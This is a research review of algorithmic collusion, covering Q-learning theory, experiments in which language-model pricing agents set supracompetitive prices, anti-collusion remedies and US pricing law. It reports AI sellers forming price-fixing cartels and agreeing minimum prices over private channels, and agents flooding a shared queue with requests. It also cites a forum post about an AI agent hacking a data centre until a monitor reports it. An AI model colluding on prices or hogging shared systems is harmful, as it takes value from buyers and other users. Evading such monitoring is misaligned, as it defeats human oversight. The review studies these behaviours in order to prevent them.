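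Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study almost the same learners, which they call oblivious, but have them add random changes to their prices every period. If these changes shrink quickly enough, average prices settle by chance anywhere in a continuous range from competitive to nearly monopolistic. If the changes don't shrink and are large enough, then apart from those changes, prices converge to the competitive level. The proof requires more of this exploration than seems necessary, since simulations still converged in 18 markets that violated its condition by a wide margin.

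The independent changes make some of the variation in each seller's price unrelated to its rival's price, which weakens the correlation that causes the bias. Wu and Zeevi therefore interpret high prices among such sellers as "failures to learn" rather than collusion.

Wu and Zeevi also argue that sellers have a reason to keep exploring. If one seller varies its price much more than the others, its estimates become accurate while theirs generally stay wrong, so each seller wants to explore more than its rivals. In the example above, randomly moving the price up or down by 0.1 costs a seller about 0.01 per period, or 2% of its competitive profit. Sellers that include rivals' prices in their model avoid this permanent cost, so Wu and Zeevi conclude that ignoring rivals is a losing strategy.

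That conclusion depends on comparing informed sellers with oblivious ones that never stop exploring. Two firms that experimented once and then drifted to the monopoly price would both earn more than competitive profits, and might see no reason to buy data on each other's prices or resume experimenting.

### Which results conflict

| Result | Learners | Most important condition | Proved outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
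| Bertrand and colleagues | Two Q-learners with one shared table | Optimistic starting values | A cooperative policy |
| Askenazi-Golan and colleagues | Separate Q-learners or gradient learners | Start near a strict equilibrium | They stay there, whether it is collusive or competitive |
| Possnig | Firms that gradually improve their output policies | What the shared state records | Competition is learnable with some states and not others |
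| Wang and Wu | Agents that test beliefs about each other | Less exploration at higher returns | The equilibrium with the highest minimum return |
| Arunachaleswaran and colleagues | One no-regret learner and one optimiser | The optimiser earns at least what random pricing would | Prices above the competitive level |
| Baek and colleagues | Sellers that leave rivals out of their demand estimates | Exploration stops, and starting prices are similar | Prices above the competitive level |
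| Wu and Zeevi | Almost the same sellers | Strong exploration never stops | Competitive prices |

The theorems don't contradict each other. Possnig's firms can drift away from competition because they can adjust their output by any amount. A small change by one firm then slightly changes the other's best reply, and these changes can build up. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues' learners stay near competition because they choose from a finite list of actions, so a small enough change doesn't alter the best reply.

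Wang and Wu's agents abandon competition for another reason. They never entirely stop drawing new beliefs, so they eventually leave every equilibrium, and the time they spend at each one matters. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues' learners, by contrast, take smaller and smaller steps and can remain at the first strict equilibrium they come close to.

Baek and colleagues disagree with Wu and Zeevi about which kind of exploration is realistic, and only data from firms can settle the question. Firms that constantly run price experiments should behave more like Wu and Zeevi's sellers, and firms that set up their software using old sales records should behave more like the sellers Baek and colleagues describe.

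No theorem yet covers the experiment that started the debate, in which two separate Q-learners choosing among 15 prices start far from any equilibrium. The closest result, by Askenazi-Golan and colleagues, applies only once the learners are near a strict equilibrium, and the 2026 audit found that trained pairs are rarely at any equilibrium.

Researchers still disagree over whether high prices that nobody enforces count as collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* cites a definition that requires only that learning algorithms produce prices that stay above the competitive level. Baek and colleagues' sellers would be colluding under that definition, but Wu and Zeevi would call the same prices a failure to learn.

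## Language-model agents in markets and shared-resource games

Unlike a new Q-learner, a language model has already been trained on a large amount of text, some of it about pricing and competition. A firm gives the model written instructions and recent prices and profits, then asks it for the next price. The model's parameters don't change between periods, so it adapts only through the text in its prompt. Language models can therefore collude without the long joint training that is the main practical obstacle to collusion between Q-learners.

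### Two GPT-4 sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models in the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learners. They claim to be the first to study autonomous collusion between such agents experimentally, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). They chose OpenAI's GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the best price as the only seller.

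Each period, a seller's prompt (the text the model receives) contained its unit cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and up to 100 periods of market history. The history showed both sellers' prices but only the seller's own sales and profits. The prompt also included notes the model had written for itself in the previous period. It didn't give the demand formula, suggest collusion or reveal that the rival was a program. Each run lasted 300 periods.

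Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the opening instructions. Both told the model to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. The first also told the model not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and noted that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume.

Prices rose above the competitive level with both versions of the prompt, in 21 runs each. With the first version, profits came close to the monopoly level, and prices sometimes exceeded it. With the second version, the average price was 1.69, a collusion index of about 0.48, and the profit gain was about 0.55. The second version's hint that undercutting usually sells more gave the model no new information. When agents with the first version were asked whether this was true, before they had seen any market data, they answered yes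 all 20 times.

When one seller had the first version and its rival had the second, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the seller with the second version charged less and earned more. A firm can therefore profit from a rival's higher prices just by wording its own instructions differently.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but the profit gain was only about 0.43. If both sellers had charged 1.79 throughout, the gain would have been nearly 0.9, so prices must have varied considerably between runs or between sellers. GPT-5.2 earned less than GPT-4 had with the same instructions, but it still colluded.

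The wording of the instructions also mattered in first-price auctions, where two bidders competed for an item worth the same to both. Competition should push their bids up to the full value and leave them almost no profit. Bidders earned 11.5% of the item's value on average when their instructions pointed out that lower winning bids mean higher profits, and 0.6% when the instructions pointed out that higher bids win more often.

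### Price wars on paper and in practice

The models explain their reasoning before they set a price, which gives researchers evidence that Q-tables don't provide. But a written explanation may not be what caused the decision, so Fish and colleagues tested whether changing the text changed the price.

The researchers rewound the original runs to an early period, replaced a seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erased its other notes. Over 3,024 such trials, the next price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original run. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The other notes were erased in both cases, so their loss can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. Both effects were less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, though the trials measured only the first period after the edit. Concern about price wars therefore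 seems to be one cause of high prices, but probably not the only one.

The sellers reacted only weakly to each other's prices. After a rival lowered its price by 0.10, sellers with the first version of the instructions lowered theirs by about 0.01 in the next period, and those with the second by about 0.002. Fish and colleagues interpret this as a reward-punishment scheme, but the average reaction is too weak to deter a price cut. A seller that cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.60 gains about 0.032 immediately, and even the larger reaction would cost it only about 0.02 over all later periods. These averages come mostly from ordinary price changes, so a large cut might provoke a stronger reaction.

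### Sellers that can talk

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) studied a market in which language-model buyers and sellers both name prices. Five sellers valued each lot of metal at $80, and five buyers valued it at $100. In each of 30 rounds, the auction matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and each pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. In the main comparison, sellers running GPT-4.1 could message one another in ten sessions but not in another ten.

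| | Messages | No messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average trade price | $90.52 | $87.71 |
| 95% interval | $88.06–92.87 | $86.18–89.69 |
| Sellers' total profit | $451 | $613 |
| 95% interval | $381–521 | $385–919 |

Messages led sellers to ask for higher and more similar prices. Their private reasoning also showed more coordination, as scored by another language model. But the intervals for trade prices with and without messages overlap, and the sellers' average profit was lower with messages. The figures imply roughly 43 trades per session with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150, so the sellers apparently lost many sales by asking too much.

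Agrawal and colleagues use $90 as the competitive price, but any price between $80 and $100 would let all five pairs trade. A price slightly above $90 is therefore weak evidence of collusion. The lost trades are a clearer harm, because each one costs a buyer and a seller a combined $20.

When instructions from management threatened to decommission sellers that didn't maintain healthy margins, the average trade price rose sharply to $96.26. Total profit was $378, which implies only about 23 trades.

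Newer models also agree on prices when they can talk. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, describes pricing games with three to eight sellers, each with the same wholesale cost and instructions to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, the sellers explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market.

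When the sellers had no direct way to communicate, they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list of offers. Anthropic calls this collusion too. Matching prices alone doesn't prove collusion, because competing sellers with equal costs and identical products would also charge the same price, close to cost. The explicit agreements are much stronger evidence of collusion.

More capable models don't necessarily collude less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports business simulations in which Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Andon Labs suggests that Fable 5 may have formed more cartels simply because it interacted more with the other agents in general.

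### Does a mixture of sellers break collusion?

Competing firms, unlike identical sellers in an experiment, may use different models, instructions and data. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, conclude that several of these differences weaken collusion. They used the same two-seller market, mostly with a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They instructed patient sellers to use a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient sellers to use a factor of 0. They ran each combination ten times with the DeepSeek model and five times with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The table gives average prices; the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93.

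| Sellers | DeepSeek | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| Both patient, but one can't see its rival's prices | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Pairing DeepSeek sellers with different levels of patience lowered the price from 22% above the competitive level to 10% above it. The mixed pair's price, 1.62, is almost exactly halfway between the prices of the two pairs with matched patience. This drop is what one would expect from replacing a collusive seller with a competitive one, so it isn't evidence that the difference in patience caused any further disruption.

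The results for GPT-5-mini give even less reason to rely on differences in patience to keep prices down. Its mixed pair, one patient seller and one less patient, charged 2.00, well above the midpoint of the two matched pairs' prices. As Keppo and colleagues emphasise, this was lower than the price two patient sellers charged, but it fell only from far above the monopoly price to slightly above it, which is still too high to maximise the sellers' joint profit.

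Prices also fell when one seller couldn't see its rival's prices. Keppo and colleagues didn't test two sellers that both lacked this information, so the experiment can't separate the effect of unequal access from that of less information in the market.

They also paired the DeepSeek model with a Q-learner that had trained against another Q-learner. Prices never settled within 1,000 periods and ended only 2% above the competitive level, or 8% if the Q-learner kept learning. Keppo and colleagues attribute this to incompatible algorithms. But Q-learners also stop colluding when they meet unfamiliar Q-learners, so the result could be due to the new partner rather than the different algorithm. For pairs that never settled, the researchers reported the lower of the two final prices, which makes the market look more competitive than an average would.

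A difference in model size had little effect on the average price. A 32-billion-parameter seller and a 14-billion-parameter seller reached 1.78, close to the 1.80 of two large sellers, but took 458 periods to get there instead of 195. The larger model held a fairly steady price early on, and the smaller one gradually moved towards it.

### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient DeepSeek sellers. They compared every price with the competitive price for two sellers, but adding sellers lowers the competitive price and raises the monopoly price. The table shows both prices recalculated from the demand formula.

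| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.26 |

Three sellers reached the monopoly price. Collusion weakened with more sellers, but less than the reported 3% increase for five sellers suggests. Against the correct benchmark, the increase is about 15%. This figure is again based on the lowest final price, because the five sellers' prices never settled.

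### Four models in eleven combinations

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested mixtures of models more systematically. Four sellers competed for 200 periods in the same kind of market, without exchanging messages. Lee used a cheap model from each of four families (Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek), with as little built-in reasoning as each allowed. There were eleven combinations of three types: all four sellers using the same model, two sellers using each of two models, and each seller using a different model. Lee ran each combination 20 times and measured the last 50 periods.

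The fourth column gives the profit gain that a mixed market would have if it simply averaged the results of its models' own markets.

| Models | Average price | Profit gain | Average of the models' own markets | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | | 19 |
| Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | | 14 |
| GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 |
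| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 |

A low profit gain can come from overpricing as well as from competition. The GPT sellers mostly drifted to prices between 2.8 and 3.2, so high that they lost too many customers to earn much. Buyers were worse off with these sellers than under a monopoly. They were also worse off on average with four Gemini sellers, and about as badly off with Gemini and Claude together. With one seller of each model, buyers kept nearly all the benefit of competition.

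Gemini sellers always opened at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50. Prices then fell quickly for about 30 periods before these two models almost stopped adjusting. The prices they had reached by then largely determined the final price, which may explain why Gemini raised prices in its mixtures with Claude and DeepSeek. Coordination between language models can also continue after the incentive for it is gone. In four of the Gemini runs, prices stayed at 3.00 although each seller earned less than half the competitive profit.

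The settled sellers rarely punished undercutting. When a rival undercut them after period 30, Gemini sellers lowered their own price in the next period 22% of the time, and Claude sellers did so 18% of the time. At the monopoly price, a seller could raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 for one period by cutting its price to 1.50. Prices seem to have stayed high mainly because sellers stopped looking for more profitable ones, much as some Q-learners did.

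Across the runs, the average profit gain was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On Lee's main test, none of the seven mixtures differed reliably from the average of the single-model markets for its component models after correction for multiple comparisons. The market with one seller of each model came closest, and it passed a secondary test.

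Two other experiments found that mixing models has no dependable effect. Lee describes one by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which each firm could produce two goods and had a cost advantage in one. Pairs of sellers from different providers colluded about as much as pairs using the same model. In an earlier version of that market, Lin and colleagues found that each firm withdrew from the good its rival made more cheaply, even though the firms exchanged no messages. In the double auction, a group of three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers earned slightly more on average than five sellers of either model, though the intervals overlap widely.

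So the disagreement with Keppo and colleagues is smaller than it first appears. Bringing an impatient or competitive seller into a collusive market can lower prices. Using models from different companies doesn't ensure this, because the new model may be as collusive as the old one, or may open at a higher price that the others then follow. Lee tested cheap models with a single prompt, so the results don't show how the strongest models would combine. The ranking will also change as companies replace their models.

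### Who gets the better deal

In Lee's two-model markets, the models that kept prices high didn't earn the most. DeepSeek sellers earned more than Claude sellers when the two competed, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. When Gemini competed with DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and had a profit gain of 0.59, while the DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 and had a gain of 0.87. The six-cent difference attracted many of Gemini's customers, and Gemini rarely responded. Lee reports the same order when all four models competed, but Claude's gain in those markets (0.16) was slightly above DeepSeek's (0.12).

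These differences came from each model's pricing habits, since Lee had tried to choose models of similar capability. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when one model is clearly stronger. For a week, Claude agents bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100. The agents first interviewed the employees they represented, then negotiated without consulting them again.

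Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets determined which goods actually changed hands.

People with Opus agents completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it, but $38 when Haiku was.

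The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 was perfectly fair, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no reliable difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices. Better instructions might therefore not make up for having a weak agent.

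Random assignment makes this good evidence that the choice of model caused the gap, at least for these two models. The participants were colleagues trading with small, fixed budgets, so the gap might be larger or smaller among strangers with more at stake. The gap is also a direct form of inequity between people, because each agent acted for one person and each extra dollar a seller received came from a buyer.

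### Crowding a shared queue

Language models can also overuse a shared resource. Anthropic asked a group of agents, who had no other way to coordinate, to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity. The agents wrote programs that contacted the queue 30 times a second to get their own jobs accepted. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted only 117 jobs.

The result resembles the collapse in the apple-harvesting game, but the agents in that game learned to over-harvest during long training, whereas the language models flooded the queue using abilities they already had. A single extreme run shows how bad the result can be, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens.

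Anthropic attributes such failures partly to how similarly copies of a model behave. In a separate programming task, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their version of the project. If one agent starts contacting a queue more often, its copies are likely to do the same at about the same time, which can overload a system that could have handled a few such agents.

Similar behaviour doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents could talk to each other and all settled on the same strategy, but they all defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Unlike Bertrand and colleagues' Q-learners, which shared one Q-table, copies of a language model see different messages and histories, so they can still try to exploit each other.

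## Preventing collusion without preventing cooperation

Agents that learn restraint can preserve the fish in a lake, but they can also keep prices high in a market. Making agents worse at cooperating would therefore protect buyers but deplete the fish. Choosing a fairer equilibrium doesn't solve this either, because learners that maximise the smallest return among them limit their fishing but also earn near-monopoly profits in a market.

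### What the sellers' returns leave out

Economists measure how well buyers do by consumer surplus, which is what purchases are worth to buyers beyond the price they pay. In the logit market with two sellers, it equals

CS = μ log(e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + 1)

With a = 2 and μ = 1/4, this is 0.25 × log(17.46) = 0.715 when both sellers charge the competitive price of 1.473, and 0.25 × log(3.70) = 0.327 when both charge the monopoly price of 1.925.

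| | Both charge 1.473 | Both charge 1.925 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of each seller | 0.223 | 0.337 |
| Joint profit | 0.446 | 0.675 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.715 | 0.327 |
| Total | 1.161 | 1.002 |

Together, the sellers gain 0.229, while the buyers lose 0.388. The difference of 0.159 is the value lost from sales that no longer take place. Much of the damage occurs well below the monopoly price. At a price of 1.78, close to where trained Q-learners usually settle, buyers have already lost 38% of their surplus.

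Equity between the sellers does not guard against collusion. They split the profit equally at both prices, so the Gini coefficient is 0 at both, and the sum, minimum and product of their returns all rise. If the buyers are added as a single third party, the returns go from (0.223, 0.223, 0.715) to (0.337, 0.337, 0.327), so the minimum and the product still rise and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.28 to 0.01. By these measures, the monopoly price looks fairer because it lowers the return of the party that had the most. But this result depends on counting the buyers as one party. If 100 buyers share the surplus equally, the smallest return falls from 0.007 to 0.003. The sum of the sellers' and buyers' returns falls however many buyers there are.

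### Formal tests

Sivachandran and Paleja call an outcome collusive only if the third party's welfare, discounted over time, is below its level at the single-round Nash equilibrium. The monopoly price meets this condition, since the third party's welfare is 0.327 at that price and 0.715 at the equilibrium.

Their definition is for a game that repeats unchanged, but we can try the same comparison on a lake. Suppose buyers' welfare is the tonnes of fish landed, and γ is 0.9. If the fishers grab, they land 10 tonnes in the first year and 2 in every later year, which is worth 10 + 18 = 28. If they hold back, they land 6 every year, which is worth 60. Buyers gain from this restraint, so by this test it isn't collusion. But suppose the fishers land only 3 tonnes a year to push up the price. That is worth 30, which is still above 28, so this cartel also passes the test, even though buyers could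 have had twice as much. The Nash equilibrium is therefore a poor benchmark where competition destroys the resource, although it is a good one in markets where competition works.

Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, use a definition that compares any two sets of policies. Let C be a group of at least two colluders and V a separate group of victims. Policies π′ are weakly collusive relative to π if

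Uʲ(π′) > Uʲ(π) for every j in C, and Uⁱ(π′) < Uⁱ(π) for every i in V

where U is an agent's expected return. They are strongly collusive if, in addition, π and π′ are both Nash equilibria.

The strong version is too strict for learned pricing. In the 2026 audit of 1,024 trained pairs, both sellers played a best reply in only one pair, so at most one pair could count as strongly colluding, however much buyers paid. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) applies only the weak version to the river-cleaning game Cleanup, to avoid assuming that agents are rational.

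The weak version has the opposite fault. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an AI agent that tries to hack a data centre. A monitoring program reports it to a human auditor, who shuts it down. Compared with a successful hack, the monitor and the auditor have gained at the agent's expense, so under the weak version they have colluded against it. The post concludes that no neutral definition exists and that wanted and unwanted coordination have the same structure. It compares an agreement between AI companies to slow down training with a cartel that saves on research.

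The formula doesn't determine the baseline π, as the objection says. Someone has to choose it by judging what the agents owe to whom. For example, sellers owe buyers competition, but a monitor owes a hacker nothing. Once that judgement is made, the rest can be calculated, and the law already settles the judgement for markets.

Some rival criteria are meant to avoid the judgement. A comment on the post proposes secrecy, since dictionaries define collusion as a secret agreement, but this would miss Q-learning sellers, which post their prices in public. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* requires communication as well as harmful actions, and counts observing another agent's past actions as communication. Sellers that react to each other's prices would meet that condition, but sellers that reach high prices while seeing only their own last price would not,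 although their customers pay just as much. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* calls every strategy except constant defection "collusive", so the fishers would count as colluding too.

### Penalising retaliation

If the threat of a price war keeps prices high, removing the threat should bring them down. Sivachandran and Paleja do this by changing the sellers' rewards, in a method called CURB. It measures how differently seller j behaves after its rival has cut its price:

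TV = ½ Σₐ | P(a after a cut) − P(a otherwise) |

The sum runs over all prices a that j might charge. TV is 1 if j always charges 1.78 normally and 1.54 after a cut, and 0 if j ignores its rival. Seller j learns from its profit minus λ × TV. CURB estimates TV from the last 500 rounds and counts a rival's price as a cut if it is below that rival's recent median.

The penalty alone isn't enough, because two sellers that always charge the monopoly price, whatever happens, never incur it. CURB therefore also trains each seller, every 100 steps, on five imaginary rounds in which it undercut its rival and suffered no retaliation.

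Sivachandran and Paleja tested CURB on Q-learners in the logit market and compared it with two platform rules that Justin Johnson and colleagues proposed. Under price-directed prominence, the platform uses current prices to decide which seller customers see. Under the dynamic version, it also uses past prices.

| Training | Average prices | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.81 and 1.82 | 0.88 |
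| Price-directed prominence | 1.45 and 1.72 | 0.07 |
| Dynamic version | 1.52 and 1.57 | 0.04 |
| CURB, λ = 0.2 | 1.47 and 1.47 | 0.003 |

The penalty without the imaginary rounds reduced collusion only partly, and the imaginary rounds without the penalty hardly reduced it. With λ = 0.5, CURB also brought the profit gain close to zero for three sellers and for firms that choose quantities. It worked on deep Q-networks too.

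These are the best results of any remedy tried on Q-learners, but the theorem behind them explains little of the success. Sivachandran and Paleja prove that, for two agents, no equilibrium supported by punishment is a stable point of learning when λ is large enough. The threshold is at least the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward. That gap is about 1 when profits are scaled as in the experiments, so that the monopoly profit is 1, and the experiments used penalties of 0.5 or less, which are below the threshold. The theorem also covers only equilibria, and *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* found that trained pairs rarely reach them. CURB probably works because it stops sellers from reacting to each other at all, which makes undercutting profitable even for a learner that tries it only occasionally.

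The penalty also falls on responses a seller ought to make, such as lowering its price after a rival finds a cheaper supplier and lowers its own. On the lake, the same penalty would remove tit-for-tat, which opponent shaping aims to produce. Sivachandran and Paleja suggest that a designer can choose which actions count as defection, so that the penalty falls only on coordination that hurts outsiders, but the designer then has to know in advance which coordination does. To write the imaginary rounds, CURB also needs the profit that an unpunished price cut would earn.

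A more basic difficulty is that no seller wants CURB, because it cuts the profit gain from 0.88 to nearly zero. A firm would install it only if required to, and would gain by quietly switching it off once its rival had installed it.

### Changing the market

A platform can impose its rules on every seller, whatever software they run. The results in the table probably understate how well the prominence rules can work, since Sivachandran and Paleja trained sellers under each rule but tested them without it. The results also show that profit is a poor measure of buyers' welfare. At average prices of 1.45 and 1.72, the sellers' profits are almost competitive, but consumer surplus would be about 0.65 instead of 0.715, roughly a tenth lower.

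A platform that takes a percentage of sales may have little financial reason to prevent collusion. In the logit market, customers spend 1.39 in total at the competitive price and 1.40 at the monopoly price, so the platform earns about the same either way.

In auctions, switching from a first-price to a second-price format is simpler, and it disrupted collusion between Q-learning bidders. Making sellers change prices at different times is less dependable, because its effect on collusion nearly disappears if patient learners can see each other's current prices.

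Another approach is to limit what firms can see of each other's behavior. In a quantity-setting market, Sivachandran and Paleja hid each firm's output from its rivals and showed firms only a market price blurred by random changes in demand. Collusion fell but did not disappear. Rivals' prices are harder to hide from software in a shop or on a website, because customers need to compare them. Hiding them may also not be enough, since some sellers that saw only their own last price still kept their profits high.

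In simulation, Q-learners that have learned to collude fall back to roughly competitive profits when they are matched with new rivals. But regulators can't readily re-pair competitors in real markets, and new pairs that keep learning eventually collude again. A regulator could instead make firms erase what their software has learned. A tabular Q-learner would then return to collusion only slowly, but for much of that time it would charge random prices, which are mostly above the competitive level. Erasing a pricing history would also have little effect on a language model that learned about price wars in pretraining.

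Rules about how software learns look more promising in theory. Sellers that keep experimenting, or that estimate what every other price would have earned, usually end up near the competitive price. An inspector could check a simple program for either behavior, but it is much less clear how to check a large neural network or a model that a firm rents from someone else.

### Sanctions written into the game

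In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) add an enforcer to the two-good market described earlier, without changing the agents. In that market, two language-model firms can collude by each leaving one good to the other.

In every round, a program with fixed thresholds checks public data for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a good or a firm making almost nothing but one good. A second program imposes penalties from a published list. A firm first gets a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of its profit for the round and, as a last resort, a suspension. Firms that change their behaviour can earn credits that reduce their fines.

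The design rests on a simple condition for deterrence:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability of a sanction, S is its cost to the firm and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. Given the demand and costs in this market, each firm earns 1,444 per round when the firms compete and 1,800 when each is the monopolist of its cheaper good, so Δπ is 356. A fine of 35% costs a colluding firm 630, which deters it only if the chance of a fine is at least 57%. With a fine of 100%, a 20% chance is enough.

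Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the market 90 times under each of three regimes, using three models and every pairing of them. They compared each run with the Nash equilibrium and graded it from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how much more the firms specialised and how much more one firm dominated each good.

| | No rules | Written ban only | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
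| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs graded severe | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban, a set of rules against collusion in each firm's prompt, made no reliable difference, and GPT-5 Mini divided the market more with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). Sanctions lowered the grade for all six combinations of models. The enforcer acted in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines.

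This is good evidence that language models respond to penalties and ignore instructions alone, but it is weak evidence that sanctions help buyers, because the enforcer fined firms for the same behaviour the grade measures, specialising and dominating. Firms that learned to avoid fines would improve their grade whatever happened to prices.

The grade can even conflict with the buyers' interests. In the earlier experiment that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to replicate, firms often settled near outputs of 80 and 5 for each good, which is severe on their scale. But the combined output of 85 units lowers the price to 57.5, compared with 63.3 when the firms compete and produce 73. The firms had divided the market but then overproduced, so under the welfare test they were not colluding against buyers.

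Profits don't settle the question, partly because fines are deducted from them. The reported "profit excess" of 26.6 for firms without rules is what one gets by comparing profit over a whole run with Nash profit for a single round. If the runs lasted 50 rounds, as in the earlier experiment, competing firms would have earned about 144,000, far more than the 79,829 these firms made. An enforcer that tracked consumer surplus, or just prices, would give a more useful result.

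*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists other mechanisms that might carry over from human markets, including audits and leniency for a cartel member that reports the others. Leniency works on people because they know they have made a secret deal, but two Q-learners that collude have made no deal to report. Even when agents do make explicit deals, an enforcer has to work out which agent, owner or developer was responsible, which the paper lists as an open problem.

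### The law in late 2026

American competition law starts with agreements between firms. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. According to Quanta Magazine, the approach for more than a century has been to ban backroom deals and expect fair prices to follow. But two firms whose programs separately learn to charge 1.78 have not made a deal.

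Enforcers have so far concentrated on software that competitors share. In August 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to many landlords. The two sides settled in 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *How States Are Taking on Algorithmic Pricing*. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that a federal court has let a group of states continue their own case against RealPage and three landlords. The same report says the department advises companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go. The department maintains that existing rules apply in full to new technology.

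Plaintiffs don't always win such cases. Baker McKenzie's *United States* describes a successful defence by Yardi, another maker of rental software. Courts are still deciding whether to treat shared pricing tools as illegal in themselves or weigh their effects on competition case by case.

States have gone further than Congress. By Tech Policy Press's count, legislators in 24 states introduced 51 bills on algorithmic pricing in early 2025, compared with 10 in all of 2024. The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, a federal bill that Frick cites, lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

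California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm". Davis Polk's *New laws regulating algorithmic pricing enacted New York and California* describes this as software that two or more people use and that takes in competitors' data to influence a price. The law makes it easier to bring certain civil claims, and Squire Patton Boggs' *State legislation increasingly targets pricing technologies* notes a separate offence of coercion. The ban applies even if the competitors' data are public, according to the legislative analysis quoted in A&O Shearman's *California trains its sights on algorithmic collusion*. But the main prohibition still requires a contract, combination or conspiracy, according to Arnold & Porter's *Algorithmic Pricing Bans Go Coast to Coast* (2025). Two firms that each built their own Q-learner would have neither a common algorithm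 nor an agreement.

New York's law, signed in October 2025, is narrower but stricter. It treats landlords' use of shared rent-setting software as unlawful collusion. Baker McKenzie reads both states' laws as imposing liability without proof of harm. *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that a federal court has since blocked part of the New York law on constitutional grounds, which may make other states more cautious.

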